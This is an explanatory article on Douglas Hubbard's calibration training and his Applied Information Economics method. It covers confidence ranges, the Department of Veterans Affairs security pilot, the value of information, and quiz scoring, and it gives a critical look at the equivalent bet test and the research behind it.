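# Douglas Hubbard's calibration training and the equivalent bet test

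## Why Hubbard's measurement method needs calibrated estimates

Douglas Hubbard is an American management consultant who teaches people to put numbers on their uncertainty and then tests how accurate those numbers are. The skill he teaches is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. When a calibrated person gives 80% confidence to each of many claims, about 80% of them turn out to be true. His half-day training uses trivia quizzes and imagined bets. It supports a larger method for making business decisions, which he calls Applied Information Economics (AIE) and dates to 1995. He explains both the training and the method in *How to Measure Anything*, first published in 2007 and revised in 2010 and 2014.

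Most of the estimates Hubbard wants are ranges. A sales manager can't know how many prospects will sign next quarter, but she may be 90% sure that the number will fall between three and seven. Hubbard calls this a 90% confidence interval (a 90% range, for short), meaning that the estimator believes it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. She is overconfident if her 90% ranges are so narrow that they contain the true value only half the time, and underconfident if they are so wide that they nearly always contain it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and Hubbard reads their work as showing that the great majority of people are overconfident.

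Many statisticians would object to the name. Suppose a researcher weighs a sample of a new breed of chicken and computes a 90% confidence interval of 2.45 to 2.78 pounds for the breed's average weight. On the frequentist reading, the true average is a fixed number that either lies in that interval or doesn't, and the 90% means that over many samples, nine in ten intervals computed this way would contain the true average. Hubbard, who regards the dispute as semantic, takes the subjectivist (or Bayesian) reading, on which a probability expresses the degree of belief of someone who doesn't know the answer. He argues that anyone who would stake $1,500 to win $2,000 on the true average lying in the interval would make the same bet on a dial with a 90% chance of winning, and he suspects that frequentists with real money at stake would behave no differently.

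The confidence level of an interval computed from a sample can differ from a person's degree of belief in it. A farmer who has raised similar chickens for years and never seen an average above 2.4 pounds has good reason to give the computed interval less than 90%. But a manager's mental estimate has no sampling procedure behind it, so its 90% can only be a degree of belief. Calibration provides a way to check such beliefs. A single range can't show whether the estimator's 90% was justified, but a hundred ranges can, because about 90 of them should contain the true value.

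### What counts as a measurement

Hubbard defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". The idea comes from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948 and treated information as the uncertainty that a signal removes. Hubbard bases the claim in his book's title, *How to Measure Anything*, on this definition. When people call something immeasurable, such as public image or the quality of management, he thinks they have made one of three mistakes. They may misunderstand measurement and expect an exact figure. They may not have defined what they want to measure, so that they can't say, for example, what more "flexibility" would look like. Or they may not know the methods that would measure it, such as small random samples and controlled experiments.

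Hubbard argues that even vaguely defined things can be measured. If a thing matters, it must have effects that we can detect. If we can detect it, we can detect more or less of it, and so we can measure it. A sceptic should question whether what we measure is what mattered. Hubbard gives the example of the Cleveland Orchestra, which counted standing ovations to find out whether its performances were improving. A jump in ovations under a new conductor is some evidence of improvement, though a friendlier audience would produce the same jump. To guard against measuring the wrong thing, Hubbard asks what decision the measurement is for, which usually makes clear what people meant.

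Hubbard also considers three reasons people give for why something shouldn't be measured. The first is that statistics can prove anything, and he offers $10,000 to anyone who can prove that statement with statistics. The second is that measuring some things is immoral. He answers with a case from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had to decide whether a system for tracking methyl mercury, a suspected cause of lower IQ in children, was worth more than $3 million over five years. The agency had other uses for the money, some of which might prevent early deaths, and refusing to compare them would only have meant choosing without that information. The third is that a measurement can cost more than it is worth, which is the only reason Hubbard accepts.

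A measurement can be very cheap. His Rule of Five holds that the median of a population lies between the smallest and largest of five randomly chosen values with a probability of 93.75%. By definition a random value has a one-in-two chance of lying above the median. The range misses the median only if all five values fall above it or all five fall below it, so the probability of success is

1 − 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.9375.

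If a firm asks five random employees how long they commute and they answer 30, 60, 45, 80 and 60 minutes, it has a range of 30 to 80 minutes for the median commute. The range is wide and doesn't directly estimate the mean, but it is an improvement if the firm had no idea before.

One technical objection to Hubbard's definition of measurement is that an observation can leave you less certain than before. Suppose you are 90% sure that a coin landed heads, and you ask a witness who reports correctly nine times in ten. If the witness reports tails, you drop to 50–50. By Hubbard's wording that wasn't a measurement, which seems wrong. The usual fix is to read the definition as requiring uncertainty to fall on average. The witness will report tails 18% of the time, and in the other 82% you become almost 99% sure of heads. On Shannon's scale, your average uncertainty falls from 0.47 bits to 0.26.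 A theorem shows that an observation can never increase uncertainty on average, and that it leaves the average unchanged only when it has no bearing on the question.

### Estimating the cost of computer viruses

AIE has five steps. The client defines the decision and the quantities it depends on, states how uncertain each quantity is, computes the value of knowing more about each, measures those where that value is high and repeats the computation, and then makes the decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used AIE in 2000 and 2001 in a pilot for the Federal CIO Council, a group of federal agencies' chief information officers. The numbers from the pilot are in the council's *Information Technology Performance Management* (2001).

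VA was planning a seven-part computer security programme, expected to cost about $114 million over five years. Hubbard began by asking the staff what they meant by "IT security", and they found they had no common answer. Until then the department had counted how many people had finished security courses and how many desktops had certain software. After two or three workshops the staff agreed that better security meant fewer or less costly events from a specific list, which included virus attacks, unauthorised access and disasters such as fire.

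They could then write down what viruses cost:

annual cost = attacks per year × people affected × share of productivity lost × hours of disruption × yearly cost per person ÷ 2,080

The 2,080 is the government's standard number of working hours in a year. Nobody knew the other quantities exactly. Asked how long a virus kept systems down on average, one security expert first answered that there was no way of knowing. Hubbard asked about extremes: could the average be more than a day? Could it be as little as two hours? The expert, who had already been through the calibration quizzes, settled on 4 to 12 hours. Hubbard gives these five ranges:

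| Quantity | Low end of 90% range | High end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency-wide attacks per year | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| People affected per attack | 25,000 | 65,000 | 45,000 |
| Productivity lost | 15% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Hours of disruption | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Yearly cost per person | $50,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |

The midpoints give about $14.6 million a year. All the low ends together give about $0.7 million, and all the high ends $90 million.

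A range of $0.7 million to $90 million is far too wide to be the 90% range for the total. Each quantity has a 5% chance of falling below its low end. If the five vary independently, the chance that all five fall below their low ends is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about one in three million. In nearly every realistic combination, a middling or low value for one quantity partly offsets a high value for another.

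Hubbard therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each of the five quantities from a curve that matches its 90% range, puts the values through the formula and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. (For a bell curve, the standard deviation is the width of the 90% range divided by 3.29.) The middle 90% of the results gives the 90% range for the formula's result. With independent bell curves for the virus figures, that range is roughly $4 million to $33 million.

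Simulation also exposes risk that single figures hide. In another of Hubbard's examples, a manufacturer considers leasing a machine for $400,000 a year. The midpoints of the estimated savings give $600,000, but when the full ranges are simulated, the savings fail to cover the lease in about one scenario in seven. This result assumes that the experts' ranges are calibrated. If their 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, the simulation will produce a range too narrow to be trusted.

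### What it is worth to know more

AIE's third step uses a result from decision theory that dates from the 1950s. Hubbard explains it with a company that is thinking of spending $5 million on an advertising campaign. In the simplest version the campaign either works and brings a $40 million profit, or fails and loses the $5 million, and calibrated experts put the chance of failure at 40%. The expected opportunity loss of a choice is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by what the mistake costs:

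- approving the campaign: 40% × $5 million = $2 million
- rejecting it: 60% × $40 million = $24 million

So the company should approve the campaign. The remaining expected opportunity loss of $2 million is the expected value of perfect information. This is the most the company should pay for a flawless forecast, because the forecast would save it $5 million in the 40% of cases where the campaign would fail. Real research leaves some doubt, so it is worth less than $2 million. Its value is the amount by which the company can expect it to reduce the expected opportunity loss.

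More often the uncertainty is about a quantity. Suppose the marketing expert's 90% range for extra sales is 100,000 to 1 million units. Each unit earns $25, so the campaign needs 200,000 units to pay for itself. Now the calculation cuts the curve into thin slices, multiplies the loss in each slice below 200,000 by that slice's probability, and adds up the products. With a chart that shortens the work, Hubbard arrives at $337,500. (Doing the sum directly for a bell curve gives about $325,000, so the chart is close enough.)

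An overconfident expert in this example might give the same midpoint but a narrower range, 300,000 to 800,000 units. The chance of selling fewer than 200,000 would then fall from about 10% to about 1%, and the value of perfect information from $325,000 to about $14,000. The campaign would look safe, and the company would conclude that there was little worth finding out. Hubbard therefore trains his estimators before he asks them for estimates.

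At VA, the same calculation gave a value of $286,162 for knowing the cost of the programme's optional parts, $241,790 for the number of intrusions and $151,910 for the effect of viruses. The Federal CIO Council's rule of thumb was to spend no more than a fifth of that value on the measurement. The model had over 100 variables, about 20 of them unique. Knowing any variable outside a short list of important ones was worth less than $1,000, so the team did not measure those.

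The team did only modest measuring. It sent out about 50 survey forms and got 11 back, read a Senate report on waste and fraud, and worked out the cost of a new encryption system in more detail. The estimate of productivity lost to a virus narrowed from 12–80% to 15–60%. Not every range narrowed, although the Federal CIO Council wrote that every observation narrows the ranges. The share of veterans affected went from 2–8% to 2–15%, and yearly fraud losses went from $10–100 million to $80–180 million, which is slightly wider and much higher. The initial cost of the encryption system went from $2.5–4.5 million to $1.3–2 million, so the two ranges don't overlap. One such miss proves little, since a calibrated estimator should miss one time in ten. In the book, Hubbard presents the five virus ranges as what the experts believed before any measuring, but his figures for attacks and productivity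 loss are the ones the Council lists as revised afterwards.

The analysis found that the whole programme should remove 75–95% of expected security losses, which the team put at $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion through 2006. Washington Technology's *New Evaluation Methodology Saves VA $30 Million* (2001) misreported the two dollar figures as losses before and after the programme. The analysis also found that one optional part, extra intrusion detection at about $30 million, would not reduce losses. VA cancelled it and brought its antivirus work forward by six months.

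### How good is the evidence for the method?

The Federal CIO Council compared the $30 million with the pilot's cost of less than $100,000 and declared a payback of 300 to 1. VA's staff called the method "a powerful and profitable analytical tool". There are good reasons not to rely on the ratio. It assumes the model was right that the extra detection was worthless, which couldn't be checked because VA never bought the system. Hubbard's firm also supplied the consultant on the team. The Council sponsored a second pilot with a rival method, the balanced scorecard, but it was on a different project at the Department of Agriculture, so it can't show which method would have led to the better decision on either project.

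The pilot fits a pattern Hubbard reports from his practice. He has computed information values for every variable in dozens of large business decisions, and most were zero. Typically, only one to four variables per decision were uncertain and important enough to be worth any effort to measure. He adds that his clients had usually spent their time measuring variables with little or no information value and had never looked at the ones that mattered. VA's counts of completed security courses are a fair example of these low-value measurements.

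This pattern comes from Hubbard's tally of his own consulting cases, and part of it may be less damning than it sounds. Once a firm has measured something thoroughly, little uncertainty about it remains, so another measurement is worth little. The tally also depends on calibration, because ranges that are too narrow push information values towards zero, as in the advertising example. Still, neither explanation accounts for a firm that has never looked at the variable its decision depends on.

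Hubbard cites studies of simulation, one component of AIE, as evidence that quantitative methods improve results. NASA applied both risk scores and Monte Carlo simulations to more than 100 unmanned space missions, and the simulated estimates of cost and schedule had on average less than half the error of traditional accounting estimates. This is the stronger of his two examples because itDirectly compares forecasts with outcomes. The other, a study of oil exploration firms, found a strong correlation between the use of quantitative risk methods and financial performance, but that may partly reflect the fact that firms that are doing well can afford more analysts.

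## The two quizzes and the techniques taught with them

Hubbard opens his workshop with a quiz, before teaching anything. He then shows people the answers and their scores, explains his techniques, and gives as many as four more quizzes, with feedback after each. In the workshops he has reported on, participants gave ten ranges in the first quiz and twenty in each later one. Anyone who shows good calibration early can skip the rest, which he found to be a strong motivator.

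All the questions are general knowledge. Some ask for a 90% range for a number, such as the speed a British steam locomotive reached when it set a record in 1938, or the distance in miles by air from New York to Los Angeles. The others are binary questions, in which the participant marks a statement true or false ("A gallon of oil weighs less than a gallon of water") and circles a confidence between 50% and 100%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone less confident than that should switch to the other answer. Looking up the answers would defeat the purpose, since the trivia stand in for quantities nobody can look up, such as next month's sales.

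A few of the answers on Hubbard's answer sheets are wrong. They list 1685 as the year Newton published his law of gravitation, but the *Principia* came out in 1687. They also list oxygen as 21% of the atmosphere by weight, but that is its share by volume. Its share by weight is about 23%, so someone who answered 22–24% would be marked wrong even though that range contains the correct value.

### Scoring the first quiz

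For ranges, the score is the hit rate, the share of a person's ranges that contain the true value. A calibrated person should average nine out of ten, but luck matters in so short a quiz. The chance that such a person gets five or fewer is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

Σ C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), for k = 0 to 5, which is about 0.0016, or 1 in 612.

Yet 56% of people who take Hubbard's quizzes score that badly. That is roughly the share you would expect if everyone's "90%" ranges had only a 52% or 53% chance of containing the answer. He tells people with fewer than seven hits that they are probably overconfident, and a calibrated person would score that low only about 1% of the time. A perfect ten is much less informative, because a calibrated person gets one about a third of the time.

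Hubbard doesn't accept that his questions are too hard, because he has had similar results from many different tests, but all those tests used trivia. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked psychology students for ranges that were 50% likely to contain the answer. When the students had seen the things they were asked about, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, 49% of their ranges contained the true value. For unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, only 29% did. A manager may therefore be less overconfident about her own business than about the trivia in Hubbard's quizzes.

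Some of the shortfall may also come from people misunderstanding what a 90% range is. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe an experiment in which people estimated how many of their own 90% ranges were right. People who were 90% confident in each range should have answered nine in ten, but the average answer was six. They had a fair idea of how unreliable their ranges were but had given them the wrong probability.

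Binary questions need a different score, because people choose their own confidence for each answer. Hubbard adds up the confidences to get the expected number correct. In his example a participant gives ten answers:

1 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 7.9

He treats a shortfall of 2.5 or more as a sign of overconfidence, because chance alone can easily produce a smaller one. If the ten answers are independent, each adds p × (1 − p) to the variance of the number correct, where p is its probability of being right. The variance here is 1.41 and the standard deviation about 1.2, so a shortfall of 2.5 is about two standard deviations. In this example it means five or fewer correct answers, which a calibrated person with these confidences would get less than 3% of the time.

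On average, people expect to get 74% of the binary questions right but get 62%. Hubbard's own threshold suggests that ten questions are usually too few to detect overconfidence of this size, although he writes that they are usually enough. The average gap on ten questions is only 1.2 questions, less than half the gap he requires, so a typical participant would usually fall below the threshold. The average over many people is much better evidence of overconfidence than any one person's score. Nearly a third of participants expected to get 80% or more right, but they got 64%, barely better than everyone else.

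### Reasons for and against

In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jon Baron says his impression of the research is that no mathematical fix for overly narrow ranges works consistently, but that some psychological techniques might help a lot. One difficulty with multiplying the widths by some factor is that people differ in how overconfident they are, so a factor that corrected one person's ranges would make another's far too wide.

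Hubbard found that no single technique was enough, and he teaches five together. One is repeated quizzes with feedback, and another is the equivalent bet test, in which people compare a bet on their own estimate with a bet on a dial. The other three change how people arrive at an estimate.

One technique is to write down two reasons why an estimate is sound and two reasons why it could be wrong. For example, a forecast of a new product's sales may be sound because it matches the sales of similar products with similar advertising. But some of those products may have failed disastrously or become runaway successes, and remembering them may persuade the forecaster to widen the range. Hubbard says researchers have found that this technique significantly improves calibration by itself.

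The experiments support only half of it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, people spent about three minutes on each question, listing every reason they could find for and against both answers. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they said they were 90% or 100% sure of.

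In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer helped, but writing a reason for it did nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing one of each, which is closest to Hubbard's advice, helped slightly, but this could have been chance. Koriat and colleagues then had another 44 people write both reasons before choosing an answer, and that didn't help either. When people wrote both, the reason against often only qualified the reason for.

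Two objections may work better than one, because the second is less likely to only qualify the answer. Still, someone using Hubbard's technique would do well to start with the objections and could probably leave out the supporting reasons. Finding objections takes effort, and 11 of the 66 people who had to write only objections wrote mostly supporting reasons instead.

It also doesn't always work outside the laboratory. Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied lawyers' predictions of whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. Some of the lawyers had to think of reasons why they might fail, but this didn't improve their calibration.

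### Two bounds instead of one guess

The next technique deals with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to whatever number a person has in mind. Block and Harper recount a demonstration in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel landed on 10, and 45 percent when it landed on 65.

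Hubbard thinks people do something similar to themselves. They think of a single number, then add and subtract a bit for error, which makes the range too narrow. So he has them ignore the single number and treat each bound as a binary question. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance on either side, so the estimator should be 95% sure that the true value is below the upper bound, and should raise that bound until she is. Then she does the same for the lower bound. His later quiz sheets have these 95% chances printed above the two columns.

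Good evidence supports asking about the bounds separately. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave two separate 90% bounds. Mathematically, both methods should produce the same range if the 80% range has an equal chance of a miss on each side.

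Anchoring may not be the reason, though. Soll and Klayman suggested that people who estimate two bounds separately draw on more of what they know. Block and Harper tested the anchoring explanation by having some students write down a best guess before giving a range. This made the students less overconfident, although on Hubbard's account it should have done no good and might have made their ranges narrower. Students who saw someone else's guess moved their estimates towards it, but were no more overconfident than students who saw no guess. A manager who likes to begin with a best guess has little reason to stop, as long as she then questions each bound.

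### Starting from absurd values

Hubbard's last technique is meant to make anchoring useful. The estimator starts with an absurdly wide range and removes values she knows to be impossible or very unlikely. If she has no idea what a plastics factory will cost, she can start with $1,000 to $10 billion. The equipment alone costs $12 million, so she raises the lower bound. A cost of $1 billion would be more than that of all the company's other factories combined, so she lowers the upper bound. Hubbard calls this the absurdity test. The estimator asks "What values do I know to be ridiculous?" instead of asking what the value could be.

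He used it on a woman who had given 100 to 120 feet as her 90% range for the wingspan of a Boeing 747. She told him it was a pure guess. He pointed out that a 20-foot range is very narrow for someone with no idea, and asked whether the wingspan could be 20 feet. She was sure it couldn't. She thought less than 50 feet was not very likely, so she made 50 her lower bound. She also ruled out more than 500 feet. When he tried 300 feet, the length of a football field, she understood what he was doing and settled on 250, which made her new range 50 to 250 feet.

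The wingspan on Hubbard's answer sheet is 196 feet, so her first range missed and her second hit. The second range was ten times as wide and so more likely to hit, which means one success proves little. The dialogue does show what people often mean by "no idea", since she couldn't have named the wingspan but knew enough to rule out most numbers. The method also carries some risk, because her lower bound was a number Hubbard had just suggested, and if he had asked about 80 feet she might have taken that instead. An interviewer who knows the answer, or has a stake in it, could steer an estimate this way without meaning to.

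A trained estimator can resist settling on too narrow a range. The VA's security expert first gave answers about virus downtime that suggested a range of 6 to 10 hours, but then he thought back to the quizzes and widened it to 4 to 12.

The best evidence for starting wide comes from a related method. For a doctoral dissertation, Haran showed people the whole span of possible values, divided into intervals, and had them give a probability for each interval. This reduced their overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Haran's method takes more work than the absurdity test, so the result may not fully carry over.

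### The online course

Hubbard's firm also sells the training as an online course, Calibrated Probability Assessments, which takes three to four hours and has six video modules and six quizzes. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes each module. The first gives a benchmark quiz of ten range questions and ten binary questions, and the second explains overconfidence and goes through the results. The third teaches the equivalent bet test and gives another quiz of the same length. In the fourth, trainees learn that most people still don't widen their ranges enough, are told to start with extremely wide ones, and answer twenty questions of each kind. The fifth has three more quizzes of that length. The sixth covers real-world estimates and encourages trainees to keep score of their own. In total, a trainee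 gives 100 ranges and answers 100 binary questions.

The course teaches a routine of four steps for every question:

1. Make a first estimate, starting very wide if it is a range.
2. Apply the equivalent bet test.
3. Assume the answer is wrong, explain why, and revise it.
4. Make any adjustment that feedback on earlier quizzes recommended.

The third step is a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. For example, someone estimating Toronto's population supposes the true figure lies outside her range, realises she knows very little about the city, and widens the range. The routine has no step for listing reasons in favour of the estimate, which fits what Koriat and colleagues found.

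But a premortem can hardly make anyone more confident. Kelly and Mandel criticise the course for this imbalance. Its examples focus on overconfidence, and its scoring tables have two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. This does no harm to people who are overconfident, but someone who was already calibrated could become underconfident.

The course also tells trainees how to interpret their scores on a 20-question quiz. On the range questions, trainees are likely to be overconfident if fewer than 14 of their ranges contain the correct answer, and calibrated people typically get 17 to 19. On the binary questions, trainees aren't calibrated yet if their expected number correct differs from the actual number by more than two.

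The binary standard is much stricter than the range standard. A calibrated person would get fewer than 14 hits on the range quiz only about once in 400 quizzes, and someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time would still reach 14 about six times in ten. On a twenty-question binary quiz with confidences spread as in Hubbard's ten-question example, a perfectly calibrated trainee would land more than two away from the expected score by luck alone in about one quiz in four. Trainees who take the binary result at face value may therefore start correcting a fault they don't have.

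### What a good score can hide

The hit rate doesn't measure how wide the ranges are, so someone who wants a perfect nine out of ten can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. People can also produce strange ranges without trying to cheat. One intelligence analyst in Kelly and Mandel's study kept giving figures well beyond 10 billion for the populations of cities, which is more people than there are on Earth. A range like that will always contain the right answer if its lower bound is low enough.

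The binary score has a similar weakness, because it compares only totals. Suppose someone is 100% confident in twenty answers and 50% confident in another twenty, and gets 15 right in each group. The expected and actual totals are both 30, even though the person was badly overconfident in the first group and badly underconfident in the second. Detecting this requires checking each confidence level separately, which takes far more than ten questions.

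Hubbard's score does not measure resolution, the ability to separate what is true from what is false. A person can be perfectly calibrated at every confidence level and still lack it. Suppose Ann and Bea each get 70 of 100 binary questions right. Ann is 70% confident in every answer. Bea is 90% confident in fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confident in the other fifty, of which 25 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bea can tell you which answers to rely on.

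The Brier score does. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Koriat and colleagues used it in their experiments and split it into three parts:

Brier score = knowledge + calibration error − resolution

Here "knowledge" depends only on the share of correct answers, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both women. Neither has any calibration error. Ann's resolution is zero, so her score is 0.21. Bea's hit rates of 90% and 50% each differ from her average by 20 points, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and her score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17.

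For ranges, statisticians have a rule that also penalises width. A 90% range scores its width, plus 20 times the distance by which it misses, if it misses. Again, lower is better. With a wingspan of 196 feet, it gives these scores:

| Range for the 747 (feet) | Width | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–120 | 20 | 76 | 1,540 |
| 50–250 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 180–210 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
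| 0–10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The three ranges that contain the answer would count equally towards a hit rate, but under this score the absurd one comes last. The factor of 20 also means that an estimator does best by giving her honest bounds. If she raises the upper bound by a foot, she loses one point for certain, but avoids losing 20 if the true value lies above it. Raising it is worthwhile until the chance of a higher value falls to one in twenty, when she is 95% sure that the value is below her bound. Hubbard's separate questions about the two bounds lead to the same 95% confidence in each.

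The rule is harder to use in a workshop because a score in feet can't be added to a score in years. Block and Harper avoided that problem by dividing each upper bound by the lower one. Among students who weren't warned about overconfidence, the upper bound was typically 1.7 times the lower for familiar quantities and 3.6 times for unfamiliar ones. The students recognized that they knew less about Singapore than about bicycles and gave wider ranges, but they didn't widen them enough.

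## The equivalent bet test

A hit rate takes many questions and an answer sheet. Hubbard's equivalent bet test needs neither, because it compares a person's range with her own beliefs. She imagines that she can win $1,000 in one of two ways:

- She bets on her range, and wins $1,000 if the true value lies between her bounds.
- She spins a dial, and wins $1,000 if it stops on a slice that covers 90% of the circle.

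In the equivalent bet test, someone who has given a 90% range for a quantity chooses between two bets with the same prize. She can bet that the true value falls within her range, or she can spin a dial that gives her a 90% chance of winning. If she prefers the dial, she presumably thinks it more likely to pay, so she is less than 90% sure of her range and should widen it. If she prefers to bet on her range, she is more than 90% sure of it and should narrow it. When she has no preference between the bets, she has her 90% range.

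One of Hubbard's quiz questions asks for the year in which Newton published his law of gravitation. Suppose someone answers 1670 to 1690 (all the bounds here are invented). She finds that she would rather have the dial, so she widens the range to 1640–1710, and now she has no preference. If she had started with 1500–1800, she would have chosen to bet on the range, and then narrowed it. If she is 60%, 90% and 99% sure of the three ranges, the bets compare like this:

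| Range | Her confidence | Average winnings on the range | Average winnings on the dial | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1670–1690 | 60% | $600 | $900 | Dial, so widen |
| 1640–1710 | 90% | $900 | $900 | Either |
| 1500–1800 | 99% | $990 | $900 | Range, so narrow |

She doesn't need to know the percentages in the second column, only which bet she prefers. All three ranges contain the right year, 1687, so her first range would have counted as a hit, but she was still wrong to call it a 90% range.

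### Moving the range or moving the dial

With a binary question, the person adjusts the dial and keeps the same answer. In Hubbard's example, someone says she is 80% confident in her answer to the question of whether Napoleon was born on Corsica. She compares a bet on that answer with a dial that pays 80% of the time. If she prefers the dial, she is less than 80% sure. If a dial that pays 70% of the time then seems as good as betting on her answer, she should write down 70% as her confidence.

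People can also use this approach for quantities, by keeping a value fixed and looking for the probability that matches it. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment comparing it with the opposite approach, in which the wheel's probability is fixed and people look for the value, as in Hubbard's test for ranges. Fixing the value gave slightly but consistently better results, including on accuracy. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. An estimator who gets stuck adjusting her bounds could therefore leave them alone and ask what chance of winning on the wheel would make the two bets equally attractive. If the answer is 60%, her range is still much too narrow.

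A stricter variant tests each bound separately, using a dial that pays 95% of the time. For the upper bound of 1640–1710, she chooses between winning $1,000 if Newton's book came out by 1710 and spinning the dial for the same prize. Suppose she is certain that the book was out by 1710 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it appeared before 1640. The whole range passes the ordinary test because she is 90% sure of it, but both bounds fail the stricter test, and she should move both to earlier years. The stricter test matters for the simulations in AIE because they assume a 5% chance that the true value falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. *How to calibrate your confidence intervals*, a post on LessWrong, recommends checking each bound at 95% and then trying the equivalent bet again on the whole range.

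### Why both bets have the same prize

The idea behind the test is much older than Hubbard's training. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose work on it appeared in 1931, and to the statistician Leonard Savage, who developed it in the 1950s. On this approach, a person's probability for an event is p if she is indifferent between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the event happens, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from a box in which a proportion p of the balls are red.

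Decision analysts later turned this definition into an interview technique. In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) describe how their group at the Stanford Research Institute elicited probabilities from experts. Martin-Vegue, in *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test*, identifies Hubbard's test with their "probability wheel". The 1975 paper also describes an "equivalent urn", a name that Hubbard says some psychologists use for the equivalent bet.

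The two bets have the same prize so that the estimator's attitude to risk cancels out. Let q be her confidence in the range, and let u(win) and u(lose) be how much she values ending up with and without the $1,000. The range is then worth q × u(win) + (1 − q) × u(lose) to her. The dial is worth the same expression with 0.9 in place of q. Subtracting one from the other gives

value of the range − value of the dial = (q − 0.9) × (u(win) − u(lose)).

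She would rather have $1,000 than not, so the last bracket is positive, and the difference is zero only if q = 0.9, however much she dislikes risk. If she were asked instead what sure sum she would take in place of the bet, her answer would also depend on how much she dislikes risk. When Heath and Tversky had students price a coin toss for $15, the average price was $7, although such a bet pays $7.50 on average.

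The derivation assumes that the $1,000 is worth the same to her whichever way she wins it. That is reasonable for a question about Newton. But a manager who bets that her own project will finish on time may also get a bonus if she wins. The extra $1,000 might then mean less to her, which would tilt her towards the dial. The derivation also assumes that the person taking the test cares only about the money, not about being right, and that she values a 90% chance based on her own judgement as much as a 90% chance on a dial.

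Even if all this holds, indifference shows only that she is 90% sure. Someone whose ranges miss half the time will still pass if they sincerely believe in them. The test can correct ranges that people don't really believe in, like many of those in the experiment Mandelkern described. One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that the wheel would add much because they thought they already made this comparison naturally, but Mandelkern's participants evidently didn't.

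The test also depends on honesty. Martin-Vegue promised to buy a friend lunch if the friend's 90% range for the length of a Chevy Suburban contained the true length. The friend said 1 foot to 50 feet and refused to change it. The bet test would correctly show that he was more than 90% sure, but if the bets were real, he would have no reason to narrow the range, because he was certain to win by betting on it. On a binary question, a cheat could claim to be 100% confident and then choose the dial, which would then be set to always pay.

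Anyone who wants to reward good estimates with real money therefore needs another scheme. One is the scoring rule that penalizes wide ranges as well as misses. Another is a game that a second commenter on the LessWrong post learned from the researcher Paul Christiano. One player gives a range that she thinks has a 50% chance of containing the answer, and her opponent decides whether to bet on the inside or the outside. The opponent bets on the inside if the range is too wide and on the outside if it is too narrow. For 90% ranges, the stakes would have to be uneven, with $9 on the inside against $1 on the outside.

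### What a preference for the dial shows

Hubbard reports that about 80% of people prefer the dial to their first range. He writes that this can only be because they think the dial has a better chance of paying, and concludes that they were probably overconfident. But another possible explanation goes back to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

In Heath and Tversky's account of Ellsberg's problem, you draw a ball from one of two boxes and win $20 if you guess its colour. The first box holds 50 red and 50 green balls. The second also holds 100 red and green balls, but you don't know how many are red. Ellsberg argued that people would rather bet on the first box, even though they don't mind which colour they bet on in either, and many later experiments confirmed this.

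Suppose someone finds a bet on red from the second box exactly as good as a dial that pays 45% of the time, and feels the same about green (the numbers are invented). By the equivalent bet test, she is 45% sure of red and 45% sure of green, which leaves 10% for a ball that is neither. The missing 10% can only reflect her dislike of unknown odds. The same dislike could lead someone with an honest 90% range to choose the dial and keep widening her range until she was 95% sure, so the test would have made her underconfident.

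Heath and Tversky doubted that people avoid unknown odds when they bet on their own knowledge. They had 55 students answer multiple-choice questions with four options and state their confidence in each answer. The students then chose between betting on their answer and drawing from a bag of numbered chips, with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. This is essentially Hubbard's test for binary questions. When their confidence was 50% or lower, the students bet on their own answers only about a quarter of the time. When it was above 75%, they did so most of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with lotteries whose chance of winning was six percentage points higher than the stated confidence, and students with high confidence still bet on their own answers 70% of the time.

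Heath and Tversky explain this in terms of credit and blame. People who know a subject can take credit for a right answer and put a wrong one down to bad luck, while people who are guessing get little credit for being right and look ignorant if they are wrong. A dial brings neither credit nor blame. So people prefer to bet on their own judgement where they feel competent and on the dial where they don't, even if they think the chances are equal.

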